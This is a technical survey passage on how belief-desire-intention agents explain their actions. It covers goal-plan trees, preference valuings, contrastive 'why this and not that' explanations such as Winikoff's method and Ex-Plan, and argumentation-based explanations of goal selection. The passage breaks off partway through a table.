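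The *xone* answer is the shortest, but it works only if the listener knows that the conditions exclude each other. Someone who doesn't know this learns that the agent had money but not why it didn't use the kitchen. The label also has to be true, and in the coffee example it would be false because an agent can have a staff card and money at the same time.

Mislabelling a plain *one* node is worse, because the valuing rule infers a preference when the agent passes over an available option. If the interpreter just took the first usable plan in the file, the rule still produces "I preferred the kitchen", which is unfaithful. AgentSpeaX, a later system by Winikoff and colleagues, tightens the rule by also requiring that the agent preferred the chosen plan. For Jason, which goes through plans in order, it produces no valuings unless someone supplies preference information. Davies and Esfandiari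 similarly conclude in *Ex-Plan* (2026) that when several plans were applicable, a log of events isn't enough, and the system must also record whether order, priority or some other tie-break determined the choice.

Plan names cause a smaller problem. The desire rule works well in the coffee tree because `getKitchenCoffee` is an informative name. Davies and Esfandiari restate Winikoff's method for a robot that orders beer when the fridge is empty, and give the robot's desire as `has(owner, beer)`. In a goal-plan tree, that goal would be a choice between several plans, so the rule should skip it. The plans below it have labels such as `p5`, so the explanation would be uninformative, for example "I wanted to do p5".

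### Where preferences come from

An agent can only report a preference faithfully if it has one. *No Pizza for You* (2017), by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, gives BDI agents preferences by attaching numbers to plans. Each number represents the plan's effect on a value, a general concern such as health, wealth or sustainability. In their example, a care robot has to serve an elderly user a meal. It can make toast, heat a frozen meal or get a pizza from either a local shop or a cheaper, less sustainable multinational.

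The robot keeps a current level for each value and compares it with a target. The level falls over time if nothing promotes the value. How much the value counts in a decision depends on the shortfall and on how relevant the value is to the goal at hand, which they call its salience:

```
importance(v) = salience(v, g) × f(target(v) − level(v))
```

Here *g* is the goal and *f* is a function the designer chooses. The designer might, for example, choose one under which a small shortfall doesn't count. The robot then picks the course of action with the best weighted sum.

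A simplified calculation shows how this changes a preference. It uses two values from the pizza example, the user's health and the user's wishes, with the effects given there but invented levels. Both targets are 50, both saliences are 1, and *f* returns how far a level is below its target, or zero if it is above. Health starts at 46 and wishes at 40, so health has an importance of 4 and wishes 10.

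| Meal | Effect on wishes | Effect on health | First score | Score after a pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | +20 | −5 | 180 | −45 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | 140 | 90 |

The robot serves pizza, which raises wishes to 60, above target, and lowers health to 41. If the user asks for another meal straight away, wishes have an importance of 0 and health has an importance of 9, so the robot serves the frozen meal. "I preferred pizza" is true only of the first choice, although the plans and their effects are the same both times.

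Cranefield and colleagues argue that values make it easier to explain decisions across different situations. People broadly share the same values but prioritise them differently, and these priorities stay fairly stable over a lifetime. A user who knows a robot's values can therefore predict its behaviour without learning a separate rule for every case. For example, concern for health might lead a person both to eat less cake and to walk to the shop. But the designer still has to supply the targets, saliences and effects, and citing a preference in an explanation doesn't justify those numbers.

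This approach also partly solves a problem with ordinary BDI agents, which settle on the kitchen before checking how far away the staff card is. The robot calls a separate program that compares whole courses of action, including the trip to fetch the pizza, and follows the program's recommendation at each choice. A test added to each plan's context condition makes only the recommended plan usable. An explainer that relied on these altered conditions would report every other plan as unavailable, so it has to use the original conditions to recover the robot's preference among the plans.

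The quality, cost and distance tags that Winikoff and colleagues attach to the coffee options are a simpler version of the same idea:

```
kitchen   (bad,      none, distance to kitchen)
office    (good,     none, distance to office)
shop      (veryGood, high, distance to shop)
```

With these, their program can say more than "I preferred the shop". If quality overrides the other attributes, it explains that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. If other attributes can outweigh quality, it can explain that the agent chose the kitchen, despite the poorer coffee, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. The agent that fetched its own card needs this second kind of preference, since Jo's ranking would have sent it to the shop.

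One of their sample answers is less candid. In this example, quality and price matter equally, distance matters less, and the agent starts close to the shop. The program answers that the shop is better than the other two options on quality and distance. That is true, but the answer omits price, and the shop is the only option that costs money.

### Fixed patterns

Earlier methods were much simpler. Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, compared four explanation algorithms within one model of an agent. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, describe three such algorithms, each of which looks up a single item near the action in the goal-plan tree. Applied to `getOwnCard`, they would give these answers:

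- *Nearest goal above the action:* "I wanted to get a staff card."
- *Belief that enabled the action:* "I had my own card."
- *Next goal or action:* "I wanted to go to the kitchen."

All three are easy to compute and stay short however large the tree is. Winikoff's desire rule discards the first, the goal "get a staff card", because it is a choice node and adds little to "get your own card". The third is misleading here because going to the kitchen is the next step, but nobody needs a card to walk there. The 2021 link rule avoids this mistake by checking what the card is for and connecting it to the coffee machine.

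None of the three algorithms takes into account the options the agent rejected. Their explanations can't include that Ann was away or that the agent would rather not borrow a card, so they can't explain why the agent chose as it did. Harbers's 2011 dissertation combined the goal with the enabling belief, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room", but this still leaves out the alternatives.

After testing the three algorithms on an agent that makes pancakes, Broekens and colleagues concluded that explaining any action seemed to need at least one element besides its parent goal. For an action the agent had chosen from several, they suggested citing the action's enabling condition, its parent goal and that goal's condition. They also advised designers to give such choices a meaningful goal, because an abstract one makes a poor explanation. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism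 for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, likewise found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short.

Winikoff criticises the earlier work for using fixed patterns instead of a general algorithm, and for not linking them to evidence about how people explain themselves. The first criticism is fair, but the second is too strong, because Harbers and colleagues discuss Malle's framework in their guidelines. The later method's real contribution is a systematic treatment of rejected options, along with valuings to explain why the agent passed over the ones it could have taken.

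### Long answers and repeated actions

That thoroughness makes the answers long. In the coffee tree, the six factors are the three rejected options, the goal and two conditions on the path. A larger tree might have three plain *one* nodes above the action, with five options at each and a *seq* node between each choice and the next. The rejected options alone would produce 12 factors. Two goals, three conditions and the action's own pre-condition would bring the total to 18, before the program adds any from earlier actions. Winikoff and colleagues have an algorithm that computes the answer in time proportional to the size of the problem, but an answer this long is hard for a person to read.

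Many of the factors also nearly repeat each other. In one of Winikoff's examples, a robot takes ingredients from a cupboard to make pancakes. Its full explanation is that it hadn't collected the ingredients, hadn't collected everything it needed, wanted to collect everything it needed, wanted to make pancakes, and had all the ingredients at home. Each factor is true and the rules require all of them, but a person would mention one or two.

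Some factors may be irrelevant. The rules include the pre-conditions of every earlier action in the trace, assuming that the agent could not have reached the action being explained without them. That assumption holds for a *seq* node but not for an *all* node. If an agent has to deliver the post and get coffee in either order, and delivers the post first, its explanation for fetching a staff card will include the belief that it had the post.

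The explainer can shorten the answer by citing only some of the factors, as *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* does when it cites one relevant intention and the key context around it. Or the explainer can find out which alternative the person has in mind and drop the factors that don't relate to it.

Repeated actions cause a different problem, because the rules assume that X has one position in the trace and that each condition either held or failed when the agent reached its node. Suppose the agent fetches its card in the morning because Ann is away, and again in the afternoon because it would rather not disturb her. The correct answer contains a belief about Ann's absence for the morning and a valuing for the afternoon. A question about `getOwnCard` doesn't indicate which occasion the person means, and the tree has only one node for both.

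When a plan calls itself, the beliefs in its explanation need time stamps. The cleaning robot in Winikoff and colleagues' work on AgentSpeaX checks one location, moves to the next and adopts the same checking goal again. At time 1 it believes there is no garbage where it is, so it moves on. At time 2 it finds some, so it picks it up. Both beliefs belong in the explanation because both led to the robot's actions, but without time stamps they would contradict each other.

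## Answering "why this and not that?"

Someone who asks Jo's agent why it fetched its own staff card rarely wants all six factors. Usually one thing surprised them. They may have expected the agent to borrow a colleague's card or to go to the shop, and each expectation calls for a different answer. Researchers call the alternative the person has in mind the foil. A contrastive explanation tells the person why the agent did what it did instead of the foil.

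*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Its first main finding is that people ask why one event happened instead of another (the foil), even if they don't mention the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

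A contrastive answer therefore has to cite a difference, and philosophers have disagreed about what kind. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) compares two proposals. David Lewis proposed citing something in the history of what happened that would not have been in the history of the foil. Peter Lipton's stricter rule, the Difference Condition, requires citing a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding cause for the foil. Suppose Jo's agent has both a card and money, and goes to the kitchen. "Because I had a card" satisfies Lewis's proposal, since the card would have played no part in a trip to the shop. It doesn't satisfy Lipton's, since the agent also had the money it needed for the shop. Lipton's rule seems the better guide for agents, because a reason that leaves the other option open doesn't explain the choice.

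Some why-questions may have no foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites as dissenters, argue that people also ask about plain facts because they are curious how something came about, and that a good answer then follows the whole chain of causes. A new employee who wants to know how the agent gets coffee might find all six factors useful.

### Guessing what the person expected

The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist wanted to know why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how listeners work out which alternative, or foil, the asker has in mind. They gave 200 people 15 short stories, each with three foils. One group read a why-question about the story and picked the foil they thought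 the asker meant. A second group, who didn't know the outcome, picked what could happen next. A third picked the foil closest to what happened, and a fourth picked what could have happened instead.

The fourth group's answers matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. In one story, Frank would like the room to be cooler, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act, but once Sally has opened the window, the most likely foil is that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning. The outcome changes which alternatives seem relevant, so an agent can't find the foil just by predicting what people expected beforehand. However, the participants chose from a ready-made list, which is easier than thinking of a foil.

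Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B picked people's most common foil in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two smaller models in 6 and 5. No model's choices followed reliably from its own judgements about what could have happened. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people talking to a chatbot may have to state the foil.

### Why "what if?" is a different question

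Some writers call the foil a counterfactual, which can cause confusion. A foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual, in the sense used for finding causes, is a situation in which some cause is missing. An agent can answer "Why the kitchen and not the shop?" from a record of its choices, because the question is about its reasons in the situation as it was. To answer "What would you have done if Ann had been in?", it must work out what would have happened in a changed situation, as Johnson's Debrief did when it reran the fighter pilot's decisions. Winikoff makes the same distinction and leaves hypothetical questions, including "what would have to change for you to go to the shop?", to future work.

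People also compare two things that both happened, as in "why did you go to the kitchen today but the shop yesterday?" Miller treats this as a separate kind of question, because the answer is a difference between two real situations. An agent would need records of both days to answer it. The two methods below compare what the agent did with something it didn't do, so neither covers this case.

Programs have long accepted questions with a foil. MYCIN's users, for example, could ask "Why didn't you do X?" But Miller objects that most such programs never work out the difference between the two cases. If a program prints two full explanations, the person has to compare them, and for Jo's agent that could mean comparing a dozen factors.

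### The foil as a filter

Winikoff starts from his rules for an ordinary "why?" question and uses the foil to remove factors. Most of the filtering depends on where the action and the foil sit in the goal-plan tree. If a goal lies above both, wanting it can't explain why the agent did one and not the other, so the program drops the goal and its condition. The two paths split at the closest node above both. The agent made the relevant choice there, so the program keeps the reasons for that choice.

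In the same simplified notation as before, the explanation of action X against foil F is:

```
E(X/F, T) =
    { D: N          | N is above X but not above F,
                      and N is an "all" or "seq" node }
  ∪ { B: filter(X) }
  ∪ { B: cond(N)    | N is X, or N is above X but not above F }
  ∪ { B: ¬cond(M)   | M is a rejected option at a "one" node in K,
                      and its condition failed }
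  ∪ { V: M < N      | M is a rejected option at a "one" node in K,
                      its condition held, and the agent took N }

K = the nodes above X but not above F,
    plus the closest node above both
```

The second line has also changed, and now includes only the pre-conditions of X, whereas the ordinary rules collect those of every action up to X. Winikoff argues from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation that someone who asks about X, and not about an earlier step, presumably found the earlier steps unsurprising. That is reasonable for a person who watched the whole run, but less so for a colleague who walks in as the agent reaches the kitchen.

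Take the run that produced six factors, in which the agent fetched its own card while a colleague's card was available, it had money, and Ann was out. Someone asks why it got its own card and not a colleague's. Both actions lie under the same three goals, so the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a staff card was available both go. The paths split at `getStaffCard`. The choice of the kitchen happened higher up, so its reasons go as well, namely Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop. Two factors remain:

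```
B: ownCard
V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard
```

In English, the agent had its own card and preferred using it to borrowing one. The pancake robot's five-part answer about taking ingredients from the cupboard likewise shrinks to "all the ingredients are at home". In another of Winikoff's examples, a rescue drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station, and someone asks why it did this instead of charging. The answer is that it wasn't at the station yet. The answer leaves out the low battery because that is a reason for both actions and wouldn't explain the choice between them.

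### When the foil is the shop

Winikoff's worked example ends with the colleague's card. Suppose the person instead asks why the agent got its own card and didn't go to the shop. If we apply his definition with `goto(shop)` as the foil, the filter surprisingly removes nothing.

| Factor | Foil: colleague's card | Foil: go to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| D: getKitchenCoffee | drop | keep |
| B: ownCard | keep | keep |
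| B: staffCardAvailable | drop | keep |
| B: ¬AnnInOffice | drop | keep |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | keep | keep |
| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | drop | keep |

The two paths now split at `getCoffee`, the top of the tree. `getKitchenCoffee` and `getStaffCard` lie above the card but not above the shop, so every factor attached to them stays, including the agent's preference for its own card, which has no bearing on the shop. At the top node, the rules keep the reason for rejecting each option, whichever one the person asked about. Ann's absence therefore stays too, although it is, if anything, a reason to go to the shop.

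Changing the foil to `goto(office)` produces the same six factors, so the agent gives identical answers to someone who asks "why not the shop?" and someone who asks "why not Ann's office?" Each person has to find the one relevant factor, which is the preference for the kitchen in the first case and Ann's absence in the second.

Asking about a later step helps only a little. For "why did you go to the kitchen and not to the shop?", the definition still gives four factors: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, Ann was out, and the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop.

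Winikoff's rule for ordered nodes is stricter. If `getCoffee` were an ordered node and the agent had gone to the shop, the answer to "why not Ann's office?" would leave out the kitchen, because the kitchen comes before the office in the list. If a similar rule for plain *one* nodes kept only the factor about the branch that contains the foil, the answer about the shop would not mention Ann.

Winikoff and colleagues describe a similar approach in AgentSpeaX. They write that a contrastive explanation should drop any factor that would equally support the foil, and keep beliefs and valuings about alternatives only where those alternatives are relevant to the foil. By that description, Ann's absence and the preference about cards should both be dropped. But for the details they refer to Winikoff's earlier definition, which keeps both.

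### When the person gives no foil

If someone just asks "why did you do X?", Winikoff has the program consider every valid foil and take the union of the answers:

```
E(X/?, T) = the union of E(X/f, T) over every valid foil f of X
```

A factor therefore disappears only if every one of those foils would remove it. A valid foil F is meant to be an action the agent could have done instead of X but didn't. Checking this directly would mean exploring other possible runs, so Winikoff uses a test on the tree instead. The closest node above both X and F must be one where the agent picks a single child. X must also be a possible first action of the branch the agent took there, and F a possible first action of another branch.

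Fetching the agent's own card has three valid foils under this test: borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop isn't one, because the agent would have to walk there first. An option can be a valid foil even if it was unavailable at the time. This is sensible, since people often ask about an option because they don't know it was unavailable.

This is close to "what could have happened instead", the judgement that best predicted people's guesses in Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment. But people in that experiment settled on a likely foil, while the union rule has to cover every foil. In the coffee example, the shop alone brings back all six factors, so the rule leaves none out. Lipton saw the general problem and, as Miller reports, showed that reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" amounts to asking for every cause of P.

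The test also has a gap that affects ordinary questions. Suppose someone asks only "why did you go to the kitchen?" The kitchen branch begins with a staff card, so going to the kitchen isn't its first action and has no valid foil. The union over no foils is empty, so the definition gives the agent no reasons. A working program would have to fall back on the ordinary rules, which give five factors, or move the question back to the start of the branch and explain why the agent chose the kitchen plan.

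Guessing a single foil gives shorter answers but can remove the part the person wanted. In another pancake scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation mentions that the first side is ready. Winikoff based the contrastive explanation on the foil of flipping the pancake by throwing it, which produced "I did this because I have a spatula." That doesn't answer someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Winikoff suspects that such mismatches explain why people in his experiment sometimes preferred the full explanation, and he recommends letting users state the foil.

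### A test on 1,000 random trees

To measure how much the filter usually shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each tree starts with a choice, and choices alternate with goals whose children the agent must all carry out. Every node below the top has a 50% chance of being an action. A goal has two to five children, a tree has at most five levels, and the program discards trees with fewer than 20 nodes. These settings are based on the tree for Broekens and colleagues' pancake robot, which has 22 nodes, 14 of them actions.

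For each action in a tree, the program generated a run in which the agent performed that action. At plain choice nodes, it decided at random which of the other options were available. It then compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for every valid foil. As full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly flat, so the gap between them kept growing. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

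The definition suggests why the length of contrastive explanations levels off. Full explanations of late actions are long partly because the ordinary rules add pre-conditions from earlier actions, which the contrastive version ignores. The test for valid foils also limits the length. An action in the middle of a long plan can be the first step of only a small branch, so its foils come from a nearby choice, and the filter removes everything above that choice. The agent's own card is an unusual case because it is the first step of the whole run, so even the alternatives at the top of the tree are valid foils.

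The result is good evidence that contrastive answers stay manageable in large trees, but it probably makes them look somewhat better than they are. The comparison excludes actions with no valid foil, such as walking to the kitchen. The test also gives every valid foil equal weight, whereas people may ask more often about the distant ones. "Why not the shop?" seems at least as natural a question as "why not a colleague's card?" The test measures only length, so a two-factor answer counts as a success even if neither factor is the one the person needed.

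### Ex-Plan looks for the event that blocked the foil

Ex-Plan, by Davies and Esfandiari, starts from the agent's AgentSpeak plans and its trace, the time-ordered record of what it believed, selected and did. It doesn't need a goal-plan tree. The user supplies an event from the trace and a foil, and the program works in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the event. If the trace doesn't link the two directly, it searches backwards for the last plan selected for the same intention.
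2. It searches the plan library for plans whose bodies contain the foil. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan that ran.
3. It subtracts the conditions of the plan that ran from the conditions of the foil's plan. A plan's trigger counts as one of its conditions.
4. For each condition left over, it searches the trace for the last event that made the condition false before the agent selected its plan.

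Davies and Esfandiari leave the measure of similarity open. One option is to divide the number of conditions the two plans share by the number of distinct conditions across both. Whichever measure it uses, the program doesn't check whether the foil's plan was a real option at that moment.

Their main example is the household robot that orders beer when the fridge is empty. Its owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. These are the two plans, with the one for getting a beer first:

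```
+!has(owner,beer)
    : not has(beer) & available(beer,fridge) & at(fridge)
    <- .open(fridge); .get(beer); !has(owner,beer).

+!has(owner,beer)
    : at(fridge) & not available(beer,fridge)
    <- .order(beer,5).
```

The first step identifies the ordering plan. Only one plan in the library contains `get(beer)`, so the second step has nothing to compare. (The two plans share two of five conditions, a similarity of 0.4.) Davies and Esfandiari report that the third step leaves one condition, `available(beer,fridge)`. The fourth step shows that the robot lost this belief in its eighth reasoning cycle, when it reached the fridge. The robot selected the ordering plan and ordered the beer in the same cycle.

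The answer is right, but the subtraction isn't. Writing out both sets shows that a second condition also remains:

```
foil's plan:    +!has(owner,beer), at(fridge),
                available(beer,fridge), not has(beer)
plan that ran:  +!has(owner,beer), at(fridge),
                not available(beer,fridge)

left over:      available(beer,fridge), not has(beer)
```

Nothing in the ordering plan refers to whether the robot is already holding a beer, so the plan's conditions can't cancel `not has(beer)`. That condition was true throughout the run, so it can't have stopped the robot from getting a beer, and an explanation that cited it would be false.

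The fourth step fixes the mistake here, because the search finds no event that made `not has(beer)` false. But a condition can be false without such an event. If Jo's agent never had any money, `haveMoney` was false from the start, and the trace contains no event that made it false. A program that dropped every condition without such an event would drop the real reason. It should first replay the changes to the agent's beliefs to check which of the leftover conditions were false when the agent chose.

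### Three test scenarios

Davies and Esfandiari tested Ex-Plan on the beer robot and two other programs, using one question for each. All three ran on MicroASL, a small AgentSpeak system that lets a tester script what the agent perceives and when.

In the second scenario, a cleaning robot skips the dining room because it is crowded, and someone asks why it cleaned the kitchen instead. The kitchen plan requires only that the kitchen is the next room. The dining room plan requires that the dining room is next and has no heavy foot traffic. The kitchen plan shares neither of these conditions, and both were false. Ex-Plan finds an event for each: the robot learned of the crowd, and it stopped believing that the dining room was next. The first event led to the second, and only the first is very informative to a person. Ex-Plan returns a separate trail for each condition, so the reader has to connect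 them.

The third scenario involves a self-driving car that usually turns right at a certain junction but turns left after it receives a report of heavy traffic on the usual road. The plan for turning in either direction requires the belief that this direction is the chosen route. Ex-Plan therefore answers "why did you turn left and not right?" by identifying the moment when the car dropped its belief that right was the chosen route, which is almost circular. The passenger wants to know about the traffic, which appears slightly earlier in the trace. For such cases, an optional extension to Ex-Plan can find the plan that changed the belief and the event that triggered that plan, provided that the trace links them.

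In all three scenarios, Ex-Plan found an event that had ruled out the foil. This fairly demonstrates the method on small programs where one blocked condition determines the outcome. Davies and Esfandiari didn't ask anyone whether the answers were useful, and none of the scenarios includes a choice between two usable plans.

### The two methods on the same question

For the beer robot, Davies and Esfandiari set the two outputs side by side. By their account, Winikoff's method would end with one belief, while Ex-Plan returns a short history:

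```
Winikoff:  B: not available(beer,fridge)

Ex-Plan:   cycle 8   belief removed    available(beer,fridge)
           cycle 8   plan selected     p5
           cycle 8   action            order(beer,5)
```

The history also shows that the robot believed there was a beer in the fridge when it set off, and found out otherwise only on arrival. To learn this, the user has to read a log with labels such as `p5`. Winikoff's factor is easier to put into English, but it doesn't include when or how the robot came to believe it.

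Winikoff's definition removes factors attached to goals that lie above both the action and the foil. Davies and Esfandiari's comparison instead describes it as removing the conditions that the two share, including `at(fridge)`. The condition for ordering beer belongs to the ordering plan alone, so Winikoff's rules, applied strictly, would keep all of it. The robot would then also mention being at the fridge, which both actions require. Ex-Plan's subtraction is better at removing this sort of overlap. Winikoff's test for valid foils would also reject `get(beer)`, because the robot has to open the fridge first.

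Both methods have trouble with foils far from the action. Ex-Plan assumes that the two plans were alternatives at the same decision. For example, someone might ask why Jo's agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. The plan that ran was for getting a staff card, but the foil's plan was for getting coffee. Their triggers differ, so the subtraction leaves `+!getCoffee` as a supposed obstacle, although the agent had that goal. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that Ex-Plan doesn't fully handle such cases. Winikoff's rules at least find the decision where the two paths split, but they then keep all six factors.

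Ex-Plan also depends on the trace recording every relevant change of belief. Jason lets programmers write rules that derive one belief from others, but a derived belief can become false without the trace recording an event for that change. Davies and Esfandiari suggest logging these changes explicitly.

Ex-Plan's most serious limit is that it can explain only why a foil was impossible. Suppose the agent has a staff card and money, and someone asks why it chose the kitchen plan instead of the shop plan. The subtraction leaves `haveMoney`, which was true. No event blocked the shop plan, so Ex-Plan can't provide a reason. Because the colleague was available, the same happens with the question about the colleague's card, which Winikoff's method answers best. In both cases, the missing reason is a preference.

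## Explaining why the agent took on a goal

The explanations so far start from a goal the agent already has. Jo's agent can explain why it went to the kitchen and not the shop, but not why it went for coffee at all when it had a meeting to prepare for, because the goal-plan tree has nothing above `getCoffee` to cite. *Argumentation-Based Agents That Explain Their Decisions* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla, 2020) attributes this limit to the BDI model itself. The model represents a goal only as a desire or an intention, so the agent can report only that it wanted the goal and then committed to it, which explains very little.

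In Rao and Georgeff's pseudocode for a BDI interpreter, as reproduced in *Geração de Explicações Contrastivas para Seleção de Objetivos em Agentes BDI* (Jasinski, 2022), the interpreter calls a function named `deliberate(options)`, which returns the options to pursue. The pseudocode doesn't specify how the function chooses them.

The complaint that BDI agents can't explain why they took on a goal is somewhat overstated. A programmer can write a plan that posts the goal of taking someone to hospital whenever the agent believes they are severely injured. The plan's trigger and context condition then explain the goal. But programmers don't have to write such plans, and the plans wouldn't explain why the agent set other goals aside.

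### Four stages from desire to intention

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, divide the single step into four stages. They start from the principle that an agent can't activate, prefer or pursue a goal without beliefs to support it. They compare an intention to a molecule made of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treated intentions as basic mental states, on a par with beliefs and desires. Their model, belief-based goal processing, describes how an intention forms. The last column applies the model to a coffee example.

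| Stage | Beliefs that matter | Status if the goal passes | Coffee example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | A belief that triggers the goal | Active (a desire) | It is break time. |
| Evaluation | Any belief that the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself or is impossible stops it | Pursuable | The agent has no such belief about coffee. |
| Deliberation | Beliefs about cost and conflicts with other goals count against it, and beliefs about value and urgency count for it | Chosen | Coffee matters more than tidying the desk. |
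| Checking | The agent must believe that some action achieves the goal, and must not believe that it lacks the skill or the right conditions | Executive | The kitchen plan works, and the agent has a card. |

The stages help explain why an agent dropped a goal. If the goal failed at evaluation, there was no point in pursuing it or no chance of success. If it failed at deliberation, the agent had something better to do. If it failed at checking, the agent didn't know how to achieve the goal or couldn't do so yet. A user who wants to change the agent's behavior would respond differently in each case, such as by changing its priorities or giving it a new plan. Explaining why a goal passed can be harder, because goals pass evaluation by default and the answer may just be that nothing ruled it out.

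Paglieri and Castelfranchi also distinguish an intention from the goal inside it. An intention combines a target *p* with an action *A* that the agent expects to achieve it:

```
intend p later  iff  chosen(p) & chosen(A)    & believe(A is a means to p)
intend p now    iff  chosen(p) & executive(A) & believe(A is a means to p)
```

The programs below simplify this by treating an executive goal as an intention. They also start every goal as a desire, whereas *Intentions in the Light of Goals* argues that an intention need not come from a desire. If an agent fetches coffee because someone told it to, for example, "I wanted coffee" would be a misleading explanation.

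### Arguments for and against a goal

To turn the four stages into a program, Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla use formal argumentation, in which a program builds arguments from beliefs and rules and works out which of them survive the others' attacks. Their example is a rescue robot called BOB, which has found a 32-year-old man with an open fracture of the arm. BOB must take severely injured people to hospital and send everyone else to a shelter. These are the rules that bear on the choice, in plain words:

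```
fracture             =>  severe injury
fracture in the arm  =>  not a severe injury
open fracture        ->  severe injury
severe injury        =>  take to hospital
not a severe injury  =>  send to shelter
```

A double arrow marks a defeasible rule, which allows exceptions. A single arrow marks a strict rule, which doesn't.

An argument is a conclusion together with the facts and rules that lead to it. The facts and rules must be consistent, and none of them can be superfluous. BOB can build six arguments that matter here:

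| Argument | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| E1 | He has a fracture, so the injury is severe. |
| E2 | The fracture is in his arm, so the injury isn't severe. |
| E3 | The fracture is open, so the injury is severe. |
| H1 | He has a fracture, so the injury is severe, so take him to hospital. |
| H2 | The fracture is open, so the injury is severe, so take him to hospital. |
| S | The fracture is in his arm, so the injury isn't severe, so send him to the shelter. |

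Two arguments about beliefs rebut each other if their conclusions contradict each other, as those of E1 and E2 do. An argument undercuts another if it contradicts something the other relies on. E2 undercuts both hospital arguments because they rely on the injury being severe. E1 and E3 undercut the shelter argument.

A semantics is a rule for deciding which arguments to accept together. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues use one by Phan Minh Dung. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and its members attack every argument that attacks one of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't contained in any larger admissible set.

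BOB can find the preferred extension step by step. E3 rests on a strict rule, so nothing defeats it. It attacks E2, so E2 is out. Only E2 attacks E1, H1 and H2, so all three are in. The shelter argument is out because E1 and E3 attack it and nothing in the set defends it. BOB therefore activates the goal of taking the man to hospital but not the goal of sending him to the shelter.

This result requires E3 to attack E2 without E2 attacking it back, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It defines rebuttal as mutual, and its full list of attacks includes one from E2 to E3. With that attack, E2 and S would form a second preferred extension, and the semantics wouldn't determine where to take the man. The records that BOB keeps for its explanations omit the attack, which gives the intended result. *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, a later formalization by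 Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, uses ASPIC+, a standard framework in which no argument can rebut the conclusion of a strict rule.

The evaluation stage produces two preferred extensions. BOB believes that no hospital bed is available, which is a reason to drop the goal. It also believes that a new bed has arrived, which suggests that one is available. Neither argument beats the other, so one extension blocks the goal and the other allows it. BOB chooses the second extension because it allows the goal. This may be sensible here, but as a general policy it is wishful thinking. "A new bed had arrived" would also be an incomplete explanation, because it would omit the deciding factor, a tie-break in favour of the goal.

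In the remaining stages, BOB chooses the goal of taking the man to hospital because it believes this is its most valuable goal. The goal then becomes executive because BOB has a plan for achieving it and the plan's conditions hold.

### Partial and complete explanations

To explain its decisions about goals later, BOB keeps a goal memory for each goal. Each entry records a status that the goal reached or failed to reach, along with the arguments and attacks that led to that result. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues define two kinds of explanation based on this memory. A partial explanation contains only the arguments in the selected extension. A complete explanation contains every argument recorded for the goal, including those outside the selected extension, and the attacks between them.

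Suppose a supervisor asks why BOB took the man to hospital instead of sending him to the shelter. In shortened form, the answers are:

- *Partial explanation:* "He had a fractured arm and it was an open fracture, so he was severely injured. That is why I took him to hospital."
- *Complete explanation:* "He had a fracture, which suggested a severe injury. It was in his arm, which suggested that the injury wasn't severe. But it was an open fracture, which is always severe. That is why I took him to hospital."
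- *Complete explanation for the shelter:* "Since the fracture was in his arm, I had a reason to send him to the shelter. The open fracture refuted it."

The complete explanation is more useful to a supervisor who thought a broken arm didn't need a hospital, because it includes that objection and the reply to it. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues acknowledge that BOB has to combine the memories of two goals to answer the whole question.

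These answers draw only on the activation stage. Under the paper's definition, an explanation should cover every stage the goal went through, so a complete one should also include the conflicting evidence about beds, the value of the goal and the conditions of the plan. Such an explanation, like Winikoff's full list of factors, would soon become too long for most listeners.

The memory can also contain no arguments about the decisions a supervisor most needs explained. Someone in another zone had asked BOB for help, and BOB had activated the goal of going there. The goal became pursuable, but BOB didn't choose it. Because BOB had no argument for choosing the goal, the memory entry for this decision contains no arguments, and BOB can't tell the supervisor why it didn't respond to the call.

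### When goals compete

One remedy is to record how goals conflict. *An Argumentation-based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski, 2020) uses three forms of conflict that Paglieri and Castelfranchi described. In a terminal conflict, two goals can't both be true. In a resource conflict, the agent doesn't have enough of a resource for both. In a case of superfluity, both goals are means to the same end, so one is enough.

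Their example is a cleaning robot, also called BOB, which finds dirt and then detects a technical defect in itself. It has 90 units of battery and two plans for each problem:

| Plan | Battery needed |
|---|---|
| Clean by picking up the dirt | 70 |
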